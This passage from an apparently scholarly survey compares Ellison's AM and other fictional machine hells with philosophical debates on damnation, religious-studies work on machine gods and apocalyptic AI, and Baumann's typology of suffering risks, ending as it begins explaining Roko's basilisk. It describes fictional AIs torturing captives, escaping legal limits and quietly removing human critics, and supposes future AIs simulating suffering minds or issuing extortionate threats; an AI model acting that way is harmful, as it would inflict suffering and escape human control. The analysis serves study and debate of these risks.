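Ted's killings raise the question of whether ending a person's existence can be a kindness. An annihilationist who thinks so could argue:

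1. A life can be so bad that it would be better for the person not to exist.
2. Some people have such a life and no prospect of a better one.
3. Someone who cares about them, and has no better way to help, should end it.

People disagree about whether annihilation is gentler than an endless life in hell. Ragland observes that most people consider execution harsher than life imprisonment, and by that comparison annihilation would be worse. But prisoners serving life sentences are not usually in unbearable pain. Gorrister asks why AM does not just kill its captives, and AM plainly regards death as an escape, since it works so hard to prevent it.

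Ted's case depends mainly on the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who physically stops his daughter from killing herself. Most people think he is right, because she may recover. God could permit some murders without permitting irreparable harm, because God could raise the dead. Nobody in AM's world can do that. Ted's killings are final, so they can be a mercy only if the others had nothing to hope for. In the magazine story they seem to have had no hope, since everyone else is dead and AM has already held them for over a century. In the game, 750 people are asleep on the Moon and a captive can defeat AM, so the same killings would be much harder to defend.

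Consent is a separate problem. Ted does not ask Benny or Gorrister whether they want to die, and he never finds out what Ellen's last expression meant. An omniscient God would at least know whether a person wanted to go on living.

Ted had no better remedy than killing, but an omnipotent God would have one, which is why universalists ask why God should annihilate people he could reform. Defenders of a conscious and eternal hell have the opposite problem of explaining why God keeps the damned in existence. Ragland lists four possible reasons, none of which would excuse AM:

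- Souls might be indestructible, even for God. Most theists reject this because it limits God's power, and AM's captives die when someone stabs them.
- Aquinas, on Eleonore Stump's reading, thought that existence is good in itself, so God may not destroy anyone unless a greater good results. AM destroyed almost the entire human race.
- Existence might be good for the damned in spite of their pain. Phrases like "a fate worse than death" suggest that this has limits, and the captives are well past them.
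- God might hope that the damned will repent. AM has no such hope and would have no use for their repentance.

The fourth reason is the most attractive in God's case. Ragland notes that it is a problem for anyone who believes hell must be eternal, because if God is right to hope, people may leave, and if he knows they never will, he has no reason to keep them.

### David Lewis's "Divine Evil"

The problem of evil usually concerns what God permits, such as wars and earthquakes. David Lewis came to think that this was "something of a sideshow". In a letter of 20 July 2000 to the philosopher Michael Tooley, published in *A Companion to David Lewis*, he argued that the real problem for Christians is what they say God himself does. Philip Kitcher turned Lewis's outline of the argument into the paper *Divine evil* (2007) after Lewis died.

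Lewis's argument has three main steps:

1. Punishing insubordination with eternal torment is monstrously unjust, because the punishment is out of all proportion to the crime.
2. Anyone who does this, or is even disposed to do it, is horrendously evil.
3. Christianity says that God is disposed to do it, since there could be no redemption without something terrible to be redeemed from.

He also argued that an endless torment, more intense than anything on Earth, would be infinitely worse than all the suffering in the history of life. A God who inflicts it therefore does worse than any tyrant has done, and worse than if he let every tyrant have his way.

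One of the three replies Lewis expected came from universalists, who say that God will damn nobody in the end. He asked whether this was because God would give up the disposition to punish or because everyone would "knuckle under". He suspected the second, in which case God would still have the evil disposition but never need to act on it. This is a good answer to a universalist who thinks God would torture any holdouts for ever, but not to MacDonald, whose God never intends endless punishment and uses pain only to bring people back.

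Other Christians would say that eternal torment is a metaphor. Lewis replied that if the real punishment is bad enough for torment to be a fitting metaphor, inflicting it is equally unjust.

The third reply was that the damned choose to be alienated from God. Lewis answered that he was "a contented atheist" and that alienation from God was nothing like torment. This was his weakest answer, because believers think that atheists in this life are not yet fully separated from God. Lewis still had friends, work and a physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the limit of separation as a mind alone in nothingness. Lewis's other answers were better. He doubted that the kind of freedom this reply requires was worth so much suffering, and he thought God could do far more to persuade people without taking their freedom away.

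Someone who accepts Anselm's argument will deny Lewis's first step and say that hell is just. Even then, God seems to have done something terrible by creating people he would have to damn. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig suggests that God may have created them because he could not fill heaven with free people without also filling hell, since any world with fewer damned might also have fewer saved. The damned would then suffer for the sake of other people's happiness, which is open to the same Kantian complaint as Leibniz's perfect universe.

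*Divine evil* also describes an afterlife to which Lewis's charge would not apply. People there discover who they are and go to places that suit them. Believers who love worship enter the presence of God, and atheist philosophers perhaps join a brilliant, unending seminar.

Lewis's comparison of amounts can be applied to AM. If suffering is what counts, and Ted's never ends, then torturing him will eventually have done more harm than the war that killed everyone else. Many people would hesitate to accept this, because it leaves out everything the dead lost apart from their pain. It also requires AM to last for ever, and AM is a machine in a finite world. The traditional hell is worse than Ellison's in this respect, because God could guarantee an endless punishment, as Augustine thought he would, while AM can guarantee only a very long one.

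Lewis's argument is also aimed at people who worship God, and AM has no worshippers. In *Evil for Freedom's Sake?* (1993), David Lewis called "some sort of devil" the obvious hypothesis about a God who lets evil happen, and suggested that this devil might be malicious, capricious or a fanatical artist. He wished the free-will defence some success, because he did not want a proof that all the Christians he knew were muddle-headed or worshipped a devil. By 2000 he was less relaxed, and could not see how to go on respecting his Christian friends if God is horrendously evil and Christians endorse what he does. AM's captives do not raise this problem, because none of them thinks that AM is right.

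### The evil-god challenge

Lewis asked whether the God of Christian doctrine is good. In *The evil-god challenge*, Stephen Law (2010) challenges believers to explain why an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good god is a significantly more reasonable hypothesis than an equally powerful and wholly evil one.

Most people reject an evil god at once because the world contains too much good. Law calls this the problem of good, and he asks why the problem of evil is not an equally strong reason to reject a good god. A believer will answer with a theodicy, but someone defending an evil god could turn each theodicy round:

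| A good god allows evil because | An evil god allows good because |
|---|---|
| people need free will to do good, and some misuse it | people need free will to do evil, and some fail to use it that way |
| suffering builds character | happiness makes people soft and gives them more to lose |
| heaven will make up for earthly pain | hell will cancel out earthly joy |
| human beings cannot see all of God's reasons | human beings cannot see all of the evil god's reasons either |

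In his notes, Law traces the idea to a 1968 book by Edward Madden and Peter Hare and to Steven Cahn's 1970s article "Cacodaemony". He discovered a similar 1989 article by Peter Millican after a journal had accepted his own. The challenge is that if the good-god and evil-god hypotheses are about equally reasonable, and the evil one is plainly unreasonable, then the good one is too. Making this argument does not require believing in an evil god.

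Critics have attacked several parts of Law's evil-god challenge. Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, denies that the problem of good refutes an evil god. If people cannot expect to see a good god's reasons for allowing pain, they cannot expect to see an evil god's reasons for allowing joy. Law then has no basis for calling belief in an evil god unreasonable, so his argument against the good god fails too. But a believer who answers this way can no longer cite sunsets and friendship as evidence against an evil god, and needs another reason to reject one.

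Feser (2011) objects that Law's argument does not challenge theism in general, as Law supposes. On a classical view that goes back to Augustine and Aquinas, evil is a lack of goodness, as blindness is a lack of sight. A supreme being lacks nothing, so on this view it could not be evil, and an evil god would be a contradiction. Collins, in *The evil-god challenge*, argues that a believer in an evil god could parody this too, by saying that good is merely a lack of evil. Whether the parody is as plausible as the original depends on the metaphysics behind it. Blindness looks like a defect in an eye and sight does not, which seems to favour the original. But severe pain is harder to treat as a lack, because it does not feel like the absence of anything.

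### Why AM leaves its captives anything good

AM's captives face a small problem of good, because AM hates them and controls nearly everything around them, yet for 109 years it leaves them each other's company, some hope and, at least in Ted's opinion, one sound mind. Someone who holds that AM is completely malicious could explain all three.

Companions give each captive someone to resent and someone else's pain to watch. Ted is convinced that the other four hate him. Hope makes disappointment possible, and AM can march the captives a hundred miles to cans they cannot open only because they hope to find food. A victim who lost his sanity and no longer understood what was happening might suffer less, which may be why AM keeps Ted's mind working after taking away nearly everything else.

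These explanations are about as good as the usual theodicies, and they have a similar weakness. They show that a hateful power could have a reason to leave its victims some good things, but not that it needed to leave so many. AM could have given Ted imaginary companions to watch and resent. Instead it gave its captives real company, which let four of them escape by being killed, and an all-knowing evil god would have foreseen that.

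The simpler explanation is that AM made a mistake. In Mackie's terms, this solves the problem of good by giving up omnipotence, just as a believer can solve the problem of evil by saying that God is good but cannot prevent everything. There is also less good to explain in AM's case than in that of Law's evil god, who would have deliberately created human beings able to love each other and to look forward to a tin of peaches. AM did not create human beings, so it is not responsible for those abilities.

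The captives also have better evidence than Law's readers, because AM described its hatred to Ted at length. Without that speech, an optimist in the caverns could have made a plausible case that AM was good. The optimist could have argued that AM saved five people from a war, stopped them ageing and sends them food, and that the hurricanes might be for their benefit. The two sides of Law's argument have no comparable evidence that both accept, so they have to infer a creator's character from a world that contains both good and evil.

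### What each defence requires

| Defence | What the punisher needs | AM | Difficulty in God's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved punishment | Authority to judge, and infinite status if the punishment is endless | Has neither | Finite people, inherited guilt, offences of different seriousness |
| Chosen separation | Love for the prisoners, and a door they could open | Has neither | Why anyone would freely choose misery for ever |
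| Moral improvement | A wish to improve people, and a time when the lesson ends | Has neither | An endless hell leaves no time to use what one has learned |
| Annihilation as mercy | The power and the will to end the suffering | Has the power only | Why God would not reform people instead |

If AM had created its captives, as Dobb created his personoids, it could claim that they owed it their existence. But it would also have more to answer for, since MacDonald and others think that makers owe care to what they make. If AM had a recognised right to judge people as well, it could punish them for real crimes. The punishment would still have to end at some point, because authority does not make a finite offence infinite. Anselm claims that God's greatness does, but other retributivists find this the hardest part of his argument to accept.

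Goodness is different, because AM could not become good and go on behaving as it does. A good AM would release its captives, teach them something, or let them die. Defences of hell that rely on God's love therefore fail for AM. They are more plausible for God, but mostly if people can leave hell or hell eventually ends. The main defence left for a hell of endless conscious torment is retribution, which faces the proportionality objection whether the punisher is a machine or God.

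## Religious-studies comparisons of machine gods, machine hells and suffering risks

While philosophers who argue about hell ask whether the punisher is just, scholars of religion more often ask how people react to a god and what stories they tell about the end of the world. Some have studied these questions in science fiction, and a few went on to study serious forecasts about AI. They mostly chose hopeful forecasts, so finding out whether predictions of vast suffering also repeat old religious stories would require a separate comparison of texts.

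### Otto's idea of the holy

In the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms slightly larger than a person's. Anne Foerst, the resident theologian at their laboratory for much of that decade, suggested in 1998 that people feel both fear and fascination when they face such a machine. She wanted to compare Cog's story with the one in Genesis, where God makes human beings in his image. On her reading, the image of God is God's offer of a relationship, which gives people dignity even if their bodies work like machines.

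Mary Gerhart and Allen Melvin Russell replied that Foerst had left out any likeness between God and people, and they called the result "bleached theology". They also complained that she had no evidence for the fear and fascination she described, and that her description was too close to the German theologian Rudolf Otto's account of encounters with God. They argued that nobody feels that way about R2-D2, the cheerful robot in *Star Wars*. Geraci (2007), in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, starts from this dispute. He agrees that Foerst lacked evidence and leaves the image of God to theologians, but he thinks science fiction supports her about the fear and fascination.

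Otto's *The Idea of the Holy* (1917) describes the numinous, the part of religious experience that people cannot put into rational terms. He thought it had two opposite sides. One is the *mysterium tremendum*, the terror of a being so unlike humans that no human concept fits it. Someone in its grip is awed, feels like nothing beside such majesty, and senses an active power that may be angry. This terror differs from ordinary fright, such as the fear of a snarling dog. The other side is the *fascinans*, the attraction of a God who offers love and salvation, and whom people cannot live without even though they dread his wrath.

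Geraci finds the same mixture in films. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), underground workers tend the machines that give the rich above them a life of leisure. When a worker collapses and the machines go wrong, the hero has a vision of the machine as Moloch, a god who receives children as sacrifices. Later an inventor builds a robot double of the workers' peaceful leader, and both classes desire the robot while it leads them towards ruin. In *Forbidden Planet* (1956), the extinct Krel had a technology that turned their wishes into matter, but it also gave form to their unconscious hatreds, which killed them all. The human visitors blow up the planet, but they need Robbie, a robot that retains much of the Krel's power, to fly home. The hero of *Terminator 2* depends on the same kind of machine that once came to kill his mother, and the hero of *The Matrix Revolutions* must ally with the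 machines that enslaved humanity.

His literary examples follow the same pattern. Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* ends with Machines that run the world's economy for everyone's benefit and quietly push people who distrust them out of positions of responsibility. One character calls this "horrible" and another "wonderful". In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a bounty hunter sleeps with an android and then has to kill another of the same model. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* novels, an artificial intelligence escapes its legal limits, spreads through the world's computer network and splits into several beings. They present themselves as the loa, the spirits of Vodou, and reward their worshippers with knowledge and power. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is more one-sided, because its robots revolt and destroy humanity.

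Moloch and the loa are strong examples because Lang and Gibson themselves brought in the religion. Asimov did too, in an episode where a robot decides that its space station is its Master and preaches to the other robots in words modelled on the Muslim profession of faith. Other examples are weaker because the fear and attraction in them are ordinary. Some of Asimov's characters fear losing their livelihoods to robots, and Dick's bounty hunter feels sexual desire. Otto thought numinous fear was different in kind from ordinary fear, so fear combined with attraction is not enough to identify it.

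Geraci also reports a rival explanation of the films from the film scholar J. P. Telotte, who reads robots as mirrors of human beings whom modern technology has made mechanical. This accounts for the workers of *Metropolis* at least as well as Otto's theory does, although it explains less about Moloch.

Geraci limits his claim. He does not say that all science fiction follows the pattern, he calls the pattern Western, and he notes that in fiction the machine's promise of salvation never outweighs its threat. He is less cautious when he concludes that people respond to robots as they respond to the holy. Fictional characters feel whatever their authors decide, so his examples show how writers imagined robots. Foerst's claim, however, was about people who stood in front of Cog. Brooks's account of how Cog and a second robot, Kismet, could be both unsettling and engaging is better evidence for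 her claim, as Geraci acknowledges.

Gerhart and Russell titled their reply "Cog Is to Us as We Are to God". Geraci disagrees and reverses the comparison. If people look at intelligent machines as Otto's believer looks at God, then they have put the machine in God's place, and Foerst's line of creation from God to humans to robots breaks down. He suspects that this is a bigger problem for Christian theology than Foerst supposed.

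Geraci does not discuss AM, which fits only half of Otto's description. AM terrifies its captives and makes them feel like nothing, but it offers them no salvation and none of them is drawn to it. It is also not very mysterious, since it tells Ted how much it hates him and he thinks he understands why. SUM, the computer in "Goat Song", fits the description better because the harper fears it but needs it to bring back the woman he lost.

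### Divine knowledge and the Tree of Pain

Other scholars compare machines to God by listing shared attributes. Webb's *Deus in Machina* (1996) begins with infallibility. Her examples are an assistant who insists that a total must be right because the computer did the addition, and an airline clerk who will not believe that the ticketing system has made a mistake. She then turns to record-keeping, comparing the angel people once imagined writing down everything they did with the databases that now hold their salaries, phone calls and library loans. Her title alters *deus ex machina*, the god whom stage machinery delivered into a play to settle the plot. In the fiction she discusses, the gods stay inside the machine, and people visit them by copying their own minds into it.

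The nearest thing to a machine hell among Webb's examples is the Tree of Pain in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, a structure of steel thorns on which thousands of people hang impaled without dying. Artificial intelligences created its keeper, the Shrike, a four-armed creature covered in blades. The machines are at war with a three-part God that evolved from human consciousness, and one part, called Empathy, has fled into the past. The Tree is supposed to give off enough pain to draw Empathy out of hiding.

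The people on the Tree suffer like the damned, but nobody has judged them, and any other humans would have served equally well. AM wants its captives to suffer, whereas the Tree's makers use suffering to capture Empathy and would presumably have no use for the Tree once they had Empathy. The Church of the Final Atonement worships the Shrike as the Lord of Pain, so the Shrike partly fills the role of a god in the novels, although a priest calls it "merely some organic machine from a terrible future".

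Webb also describes a comic failure to become a god. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), human programmers want to reveal themselves as the creators of the Lambertians, insect-like beings who evolved inside a simulation. Lem's Dobb, by contrast, was ashamed to tell his personoids that he existed. Egan's programmers are too late, because the Lambertians, who have no myths about creators, have worked out their own physics and proved to their satisfaction that nobody made their universe. This forces the humans to abandon that part of cyberspace.

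Webb concludes that people still depend on the concept of god to cope with uncertainty about the universe. Novels cannot establish that the concept serves this function. Her anecdotes are about real people, but a clerk who seems to trust the ticketing system may just be reluctant to argue with a customer.

"Deus ex Machina", an essay in the University of Chicago Divinity School's online magazine *Sightings*, lists AM among "omniscient digital deities". AM does not belong on that list, because it failed to foresee or prevent the killings. The essay is more useful on E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters live underground and rely on a vast Machine for food, music and conversation. They say that religion has disappeared, yet they venerate the Machine's instruction manual and later demand that the authorities make worship of the Machine official. The Machine has worshippers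 although it has no mind, unlike AM, which is conscious and borrows God's imagery but has no worshippers. The essay also describes a real nonprofit organisation, Way of the Future, which proposed in its 2015 founding papers to develop and worship "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence".

*Artificial Ascendancy*, by Anand, Nair and Basu, uses a much stricter standard. It compares the Machine and Samaritan, two systems in the television series *Person of Interest*, with the God of classical theism, who is perfect, never changes and depends on nothing else for his existence. In the series, the government wanted the systems to predict terrorist attacks, and they grew into something like divine authorities. Their knowledge and their power over people resemble a god's, but they changed as they gained that authority, and they depend for their existence on the engineers who built them. Anand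 and colleagues write that the systems take over the roles of gods "symbolically", and the evidence supports that word better than a claim that they have the attributes of classical theism's God.

### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci is better known for arguing, in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), that popular non-fiction by writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil combines science with apocalyptic religion. In the late twentieth century, Moravec and Kurzweil predicted that computers would soon surpass human intelligence and that people would copy their minds into machines. Geraci identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, desire for a new, heavenly world, and purified bodies to live in there.

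Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, restate the thesis in four parts:

1. The universe is divided into mind and body, and likewise into software and hardware, or machine and biology.
2. Moravec and others feel alienated because biological minds learn slowly and bodies die.
3. A glorious new world of computation, occupied by AIs, will overcome this. Moravec calls it the "Mind Fire".
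4. Human beings will escape death by uploading their minds into machines.

The comparison draws on religious texts including Revelation, 1 Corinthians and two Jewish works, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra. It extends to the order of events, since machines in the technological version produce a paradise on Earth before they replace biological life, much as Jesus in Revelation reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the New Jerusalem.

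This is a claim of descent as well as likeness. The 2010 article *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* calls the belief in uploading and transcendent computers "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". The two stages that the stories share are weak evidence of descent, because anyone who expects technology to improve gradually will also expect a comfortable period before the most radical changes. Historical work supports descent more directly. Geraci cites David Noble's *The Religion of Technology*, which traces the belief among medieval and modern Christians that God intended technology to establish a second Eden. Such a history can show who held the belief and when, but whether it influenced each later writer has to be shown separately.

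In *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, Ali criticises Geraci for looking at religion without looking at race. Geraci and Robinson, who included the essay in their symposium, summarise the charge as neglect of the history and politics of race and colonialism. This criticism treats the religious comparison as incomplete but does not deny the resemblance.

The thesis is hard to extend to suffering risks because an apocalypse in Geraci's sense has a happy ending. In an extract from *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* published by ThePrint, he says that the Hollywood films people call apocalyptic are only "eschatological", because they show the end of the world but not the better world that believers expect afterwards. The Social Science Research Council's outline of the stages of apocalyptic stories likewise describes a utopia that fulfils the prophecy and rewards the believer.

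Suffering-risk writers use some of the same material as Moravec and Kurzweil, such as digital minds and civilisations that spread through space, but in the suffering-risk scenarios the digital minds may be in pain. These writers also do not promise a perfect world if people act in time. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, preventing the worst futures is more promising than moving typical futures towards having no suffering at all. Because suffering-risk writing warns of a terrible future without offering the redemption that Geraci regards as essential, it is eschatological at most by his definition.

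### What the critics are criticising

Religious-studies criticism that names suffering risks is hard to find. Critics have mainly written about related ideas, and people sometimes apply those critics' conclusions to suffering risks as if the ideas were the same.

Madero (2025), in *The algorithm and the almighty*, comes closest in subject. She writes about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and reshapes society, and asks what machines that could suffer would mean for theodicy. It is unclear whether Leibniz's appeal to a greater good, or Hick's to soul-making, would cover a suffering machine. Madero also asks whether people who created such machines would bear a responsibility like God's for the new evil. Shelley and Lem raised the same question in fiction, through Frankenstein's creature and the personoids. But she does not suggest that people who worry about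 artificial suffering are repeating the story of damnation, or discuss suffering risks by name.

In Population Balance's interview *Highway to Hell*, Émile P. Torres says that transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, replaced traditional religion and offered basically the same promises as Christianity. Despite its title, the interview is about transhumanism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* suggests that implicit religious narratives may have distorted estimates of existential risk, and in particular may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overrate the danger of AI relative to climate change. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied reactions to Roko's basilisk, which is one very unusual scenario.

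Two recent academic works also show this gap. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, discusses suffering on an astronomical scale alongside extinction and personal disasters, but as a matter of ethics and trade-offs. Yee and Cordeiro-Rodrigues (2026), in *Introduction to the Special Issue "On the Problem of Hell"*, introduce new work on hell and ask why a God who loves everyone equally would let some people suffer for ever without hope of redemption. The gap may exist partly because so few people study suffering risks. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, thinks that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing them. It also guesses that such risks are very unlikely, much less likely than human extinction.

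### Baumann's three types

There is little criticism to rely on, so the best test is to compare the suffering-risk texts directly with the doctrine of hell. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann 2018), published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, sorts the risks by how the suffering would come about.

**Incidental** risks arise when people or machines cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing some other goal. They may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may dislike it but not enough to adopt an alternative. Baumann compares these risks to factory farming, where animals are kept in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products. Factory farming is several orders of magnitude too small to be a suffering risk, but a future economy might run on artificial minds that learn through something like pain. An advanced AI might also simulate huge numbers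 of people to study human psychology, or someone might put sentient characters into violent entertainment.

**Agential** risks arise when someone wants to cause harm. Baumann names three motives, which can overlap: sadism, hatred of another group, and retributivism, which he describes as seeking vengeance for a real or imagined wrong. War could strengthen all three. In an escalating conflict, one side might also threaten to bring about a worst-case outcome to make the other give in.

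**Natural** risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals already suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and the same might be true on many other planets. If humans took wildlife to other planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental. He considers natural risks the least worrying type, partly because nobody has found life beyond Earth.

AM has all three agential motives, since it hates human beings, wants revenge and, according to Ted, keeps the captives partly for amusement. But the torture in Ellison's story is much too small in scale to be a suffering risk. Ted would have to suffer for eight billion years to match the total suffering of eight billion people who each suffered as badly for one year, and a suffering risk would have to be far larger still.

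The Tree of Pain is harder to classify. It has more in common with the wartime threats that Baumann calls agential than with incidental suffering. Its makers use pain as a means, but they inflict it deliberately and their plan would fail without it.

Baumann offers his scenarios as illustrations and says that risks nobody has thought of may outweigh all of them. He also avoids describing any single scenario at length, because people tend to think a vivid example is more typical than it is. Readers who know Ellison's story are especially likely to make that mistake by imagining every suffering risk as a machine that hates people.

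### Suffering risks and damnation compared

The column for hell describes eternal conscious torment in its traditional form. The other columns follow Baumann's types.

| | Traditional hell | Agential risk | Incidental risk | Natural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tormentor | God, who imposes the punishment | Someone who wants to cause harm | Nobody who wants the suffering | None |
| Guilt | Sin | None needed; an avenger alleges some wrong | None | None |
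| Judgment | The last judgment | Only where someone claims to be punishing | None | None |
| Duration | Endless | Not fixed | Not fixed; it may last as long as the process is useful | Not fixed |
| Scale | Everyone who is not saved | Astronomical, by definition | Astronomical, by definition | Astronomical, by definition |
| Escape | Repentance or faith before death; none afterwards | Preventing it, or defeating the tormentor | Changing the incentives or the technology | Intervention by someone able to help |
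| Saved group | The righteous | Perhaps the tormentor's own side | Perhaps those who profit | None |

Only agential risks involve a real tormentor, and the vengeful kind is closest to hell. Baumann's example is a penal system that inflicts extraordinarily cruel punishments. A traditional believer would object to the word "retributivism" here, because Augustine defended retribution as deserved, while Baumann's avenger may be wrong about the offence or punish it far too harshly. David Lewis would have rejected Augustine's defence, so how closely vengeful agential risks resemble hell depends partly on whether the traditional hell is just.

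The match is weaker for sadism and hatred. A sadist can torment someone who has done nothing, and a group can hate another for its religion or ethnicity. Hatred divides people into two camps, as the last judgment does, but nobody in the hated group can escape it by repenting.

Incidental risks resemble Leibniz's and William Lane Craig's justifications for damnation more than damnation itself. In those justifications, some beings suffer for the sake of a larger good, which is a perfect universe for Leibniz and a full heaven for Craig. With incidental risks, the good is something like cheap food or scientific knowledge. The Kantian objection applies again, and few people would say that the benefit to customers makes a factory farm just.

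Natural risks also belong with the problem of evil and not with hell. A believer has to explain why a good God would permit animals to starve, and would have to explain the suffering of more animals if the same thing happened on a million planets. This suffering differs from hell because the animals have done nothing wrong and nobody has sentenced them to it.

Hell and suffering risks also differ in their victims. Hell is for beings who can sin, and religious traditions that threaten sinners with fire do not threaten animals, which cannot repent. Baumann concentrates on animals and artificial minds because he thinks other people are more likely to neglect them.

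Only the row for scale applies to all three types of suffering risk, and scale does not make hell distinctive, because Augustine's doctrine would be the same if hell had a single occupant. As a group, suffering risks therefore resemble hell mainly in being very bad and lying in the future, which is also true of many things that nobody calls religious.

Roko's basilisk resembles hell much more closely than any of Baumann's types do, because it has a tormentor, an offence and a way to be saved. These features also make it unrepresentative of suffering risks in general. A critic who shows that the basilisk resembles hell has shown this only for one agential scenario, not for artificial minds that suffer because they are useful.

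### Writers who invite the comparison

Some people who write about suffering risks bring up hell themselves. *AI doomers should raise hell*, a LessWrong post, argues that human extinction does not frighten politicians and executives enough and recommends talking about suffering risks instead. It cites the fear of hell as a precedent, claiming that medieval nobles paid for cathedrals and monasteries and risked their lives on crusades because they feared damnation more than death.

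This is a proposal to give suffering risks the function of hell, not evidence that they already have it. The post also oversimplifies the history, since nobles had other reasons to build cathedrals, such as prestige. The fear of hell worked on people who expected to go there themselves, and it is harder to produce the same fear about artificial minds that do not yet exist.

A second forum post, *How likely is it that AI will torture us until the end*, asks whether a superintelligent AI might torture humanity until the end of time, in "an eternal hell". Its author does not know why an AI would do this, but considers malice, a goal of maximising suffering, the use of people as an energy source, and blackmail of a kinder AI. The post starts with a picture of hell and looks for a cause, whereas Baumann starts with existing causes of suffering and considers what they might do on a larger scale.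 A religious origin is more plausible for the post than for Baumann's typology, though the post's author may have been thinking of films.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* opens with Pascal's wager and then Pascal's mugging. It accepts that ignoring extremely small probabilities may be the only sane way to avoid giving the mugger the wallet. But it argues that suffering risks are not that improbable, because they could happen in several separate ways, the underlying causes are familiar, technology keeps adding new ones, and the future population could be enormous.

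The first of these reasons can be put in numbers. If *n* independent pathways each have probability *p*, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten pathways at an invented 1 per cent each, that is about 9.6 per cent. The figure would be lower if the pathways are not independent, and they may not be, because many need the same technology or expansion into space. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it differs in form from Pascal's, because he needed only a probability above zero, whereas the Center for Reducing Suffering tries to show that the probability is large enough to matter.

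The philosopher Eric Sampson reverses the comparison in *Effective altruism, disaster prevention, and the possibility*, taking hell literally as a danger that effective altruists have overlooked. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some work on preventing catastrophes. In Sampson's "religious catastrophe", trillions of people or more go to hell for ever because they rejected the one true God or religion. He argues that even by secular standards this is at least as bad and at least as probable as the disasters effective altruists already try to prevent, and that one way for them to be consistent would be to work on preventing it too.

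If hell existed and had trillions of occupants, it would contain enough suffering to meet the definition of a suffering risk, which doesn't exclude suffering caused by gods. It would fall into Baumann's agential category. But although hell is a possible example of a suffering risk, it doesn't follow that the other examples come from religion.

An AI that faithfully carried out human values might build hells, because many people believe that sinners belong in hell. The doctrine of damnation would then be a cause of the suffering as well as a source of imagery for it.

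### Objections to arguing from parallels

Almost anything resembles a religion if the comparison is loose enough. Dentists warn of future pain, blame it on neglect, hear patients confess that they haven't flossed, and promise that daily care will spare them. Nobody concludes from this that dentistry descends from Christianity or that toothache is a myth. Dentists sound like preachers because both want people to change their habits now to avoid something unpleasant later, and any warning has that form.

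Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* raises a similar objection against Torres, who groups transhumanists, effective altruists, longtermists and others under the label "TESCREAL". It notes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world at least since the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If a community that works together for a better world counts as a religion, it adds, "I'm all for religion." That definition is so broad that readers learn almost nothing about a movement from hearing it called religious.

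Some scholars of religion apply the word "religious" broadly. Geraci and Robinson write that engineers who promote a transcendent future of immortal, uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work", and so compete with the churches instead of disenchanting the world. Their test is still narrower than the one Asterisk mocks, because it requires immortality and transcendence, not merely a wish to improve things. Kurzweil easily meets it, but a researcher who wants to stop a future industry from using minds that suffer does not. The reply therefore defends Geraci's thesis about Moravec and Kurzweil but excludes most writing on suffering risks.

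Geraci could also reply that he relies on several resemblances that fit together, since the alienation explains the desire for a new world and the new world requires new bodies. Coincidence becomes less likely as more parts match. But it still matters how he chose the parts. Geraci picked films and novels that suited his argument and did not count those that didn't, so his examples cannot show how common the pattern is. He acknowledged that his survey was far from comprehensive. He also never claimed that every robot is numinous, so R2-D2 alone cannot refute him.

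A comparison is more informative if the critic chooses the features before looking at the texts, counts the mismatches, and tries the same list on something plainly secular. Dentistry, for example, would score on two features in the table, guilt and escape, which is more than a natural suffering risk does.

Some scholars make more modest claims for the comparison. Lorrimar (2025), in *Science Fiction and Christian Theology*, recommends science fiction as a conversation partner for theologians because it moves discussion away from competing propositions and in a more imaginative direction. On that approach, a theologian can learn something about hell from AM even if Ellison had never read Exodus, because the comparison makes no claim about origins. Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, which introduces an interview with Singler, claims only that people use familiar symbolic frames when they try to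 explain AI. The forum posts about an eternal hell are clear examples, though people who use religious vocabulary may have other reasons for their concern.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci writes that the connections with religious prophecy call into question whether transcendent machines and immortal robot bodies will ever arrive, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He adds that Kurzweil and Moravec would answer by pointing to what technology has already achieved.

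## Fieldwork and experiments on people who liken machines to gods

Comparing books can't show whether people outside them treat machines as gods, so the anthropologist Beth Singler has studied what people write online about AI, and psychologists have tested volunteers. One of Singler's cases is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people. The idea frightened at least one person who heard of it.

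### The argument Roko posted

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the argument on LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. It was hard for outsiders to follow. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) identifies at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong had encountered.

The main thought experiments come from decision theory, and LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* introduces them with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get $1 each.

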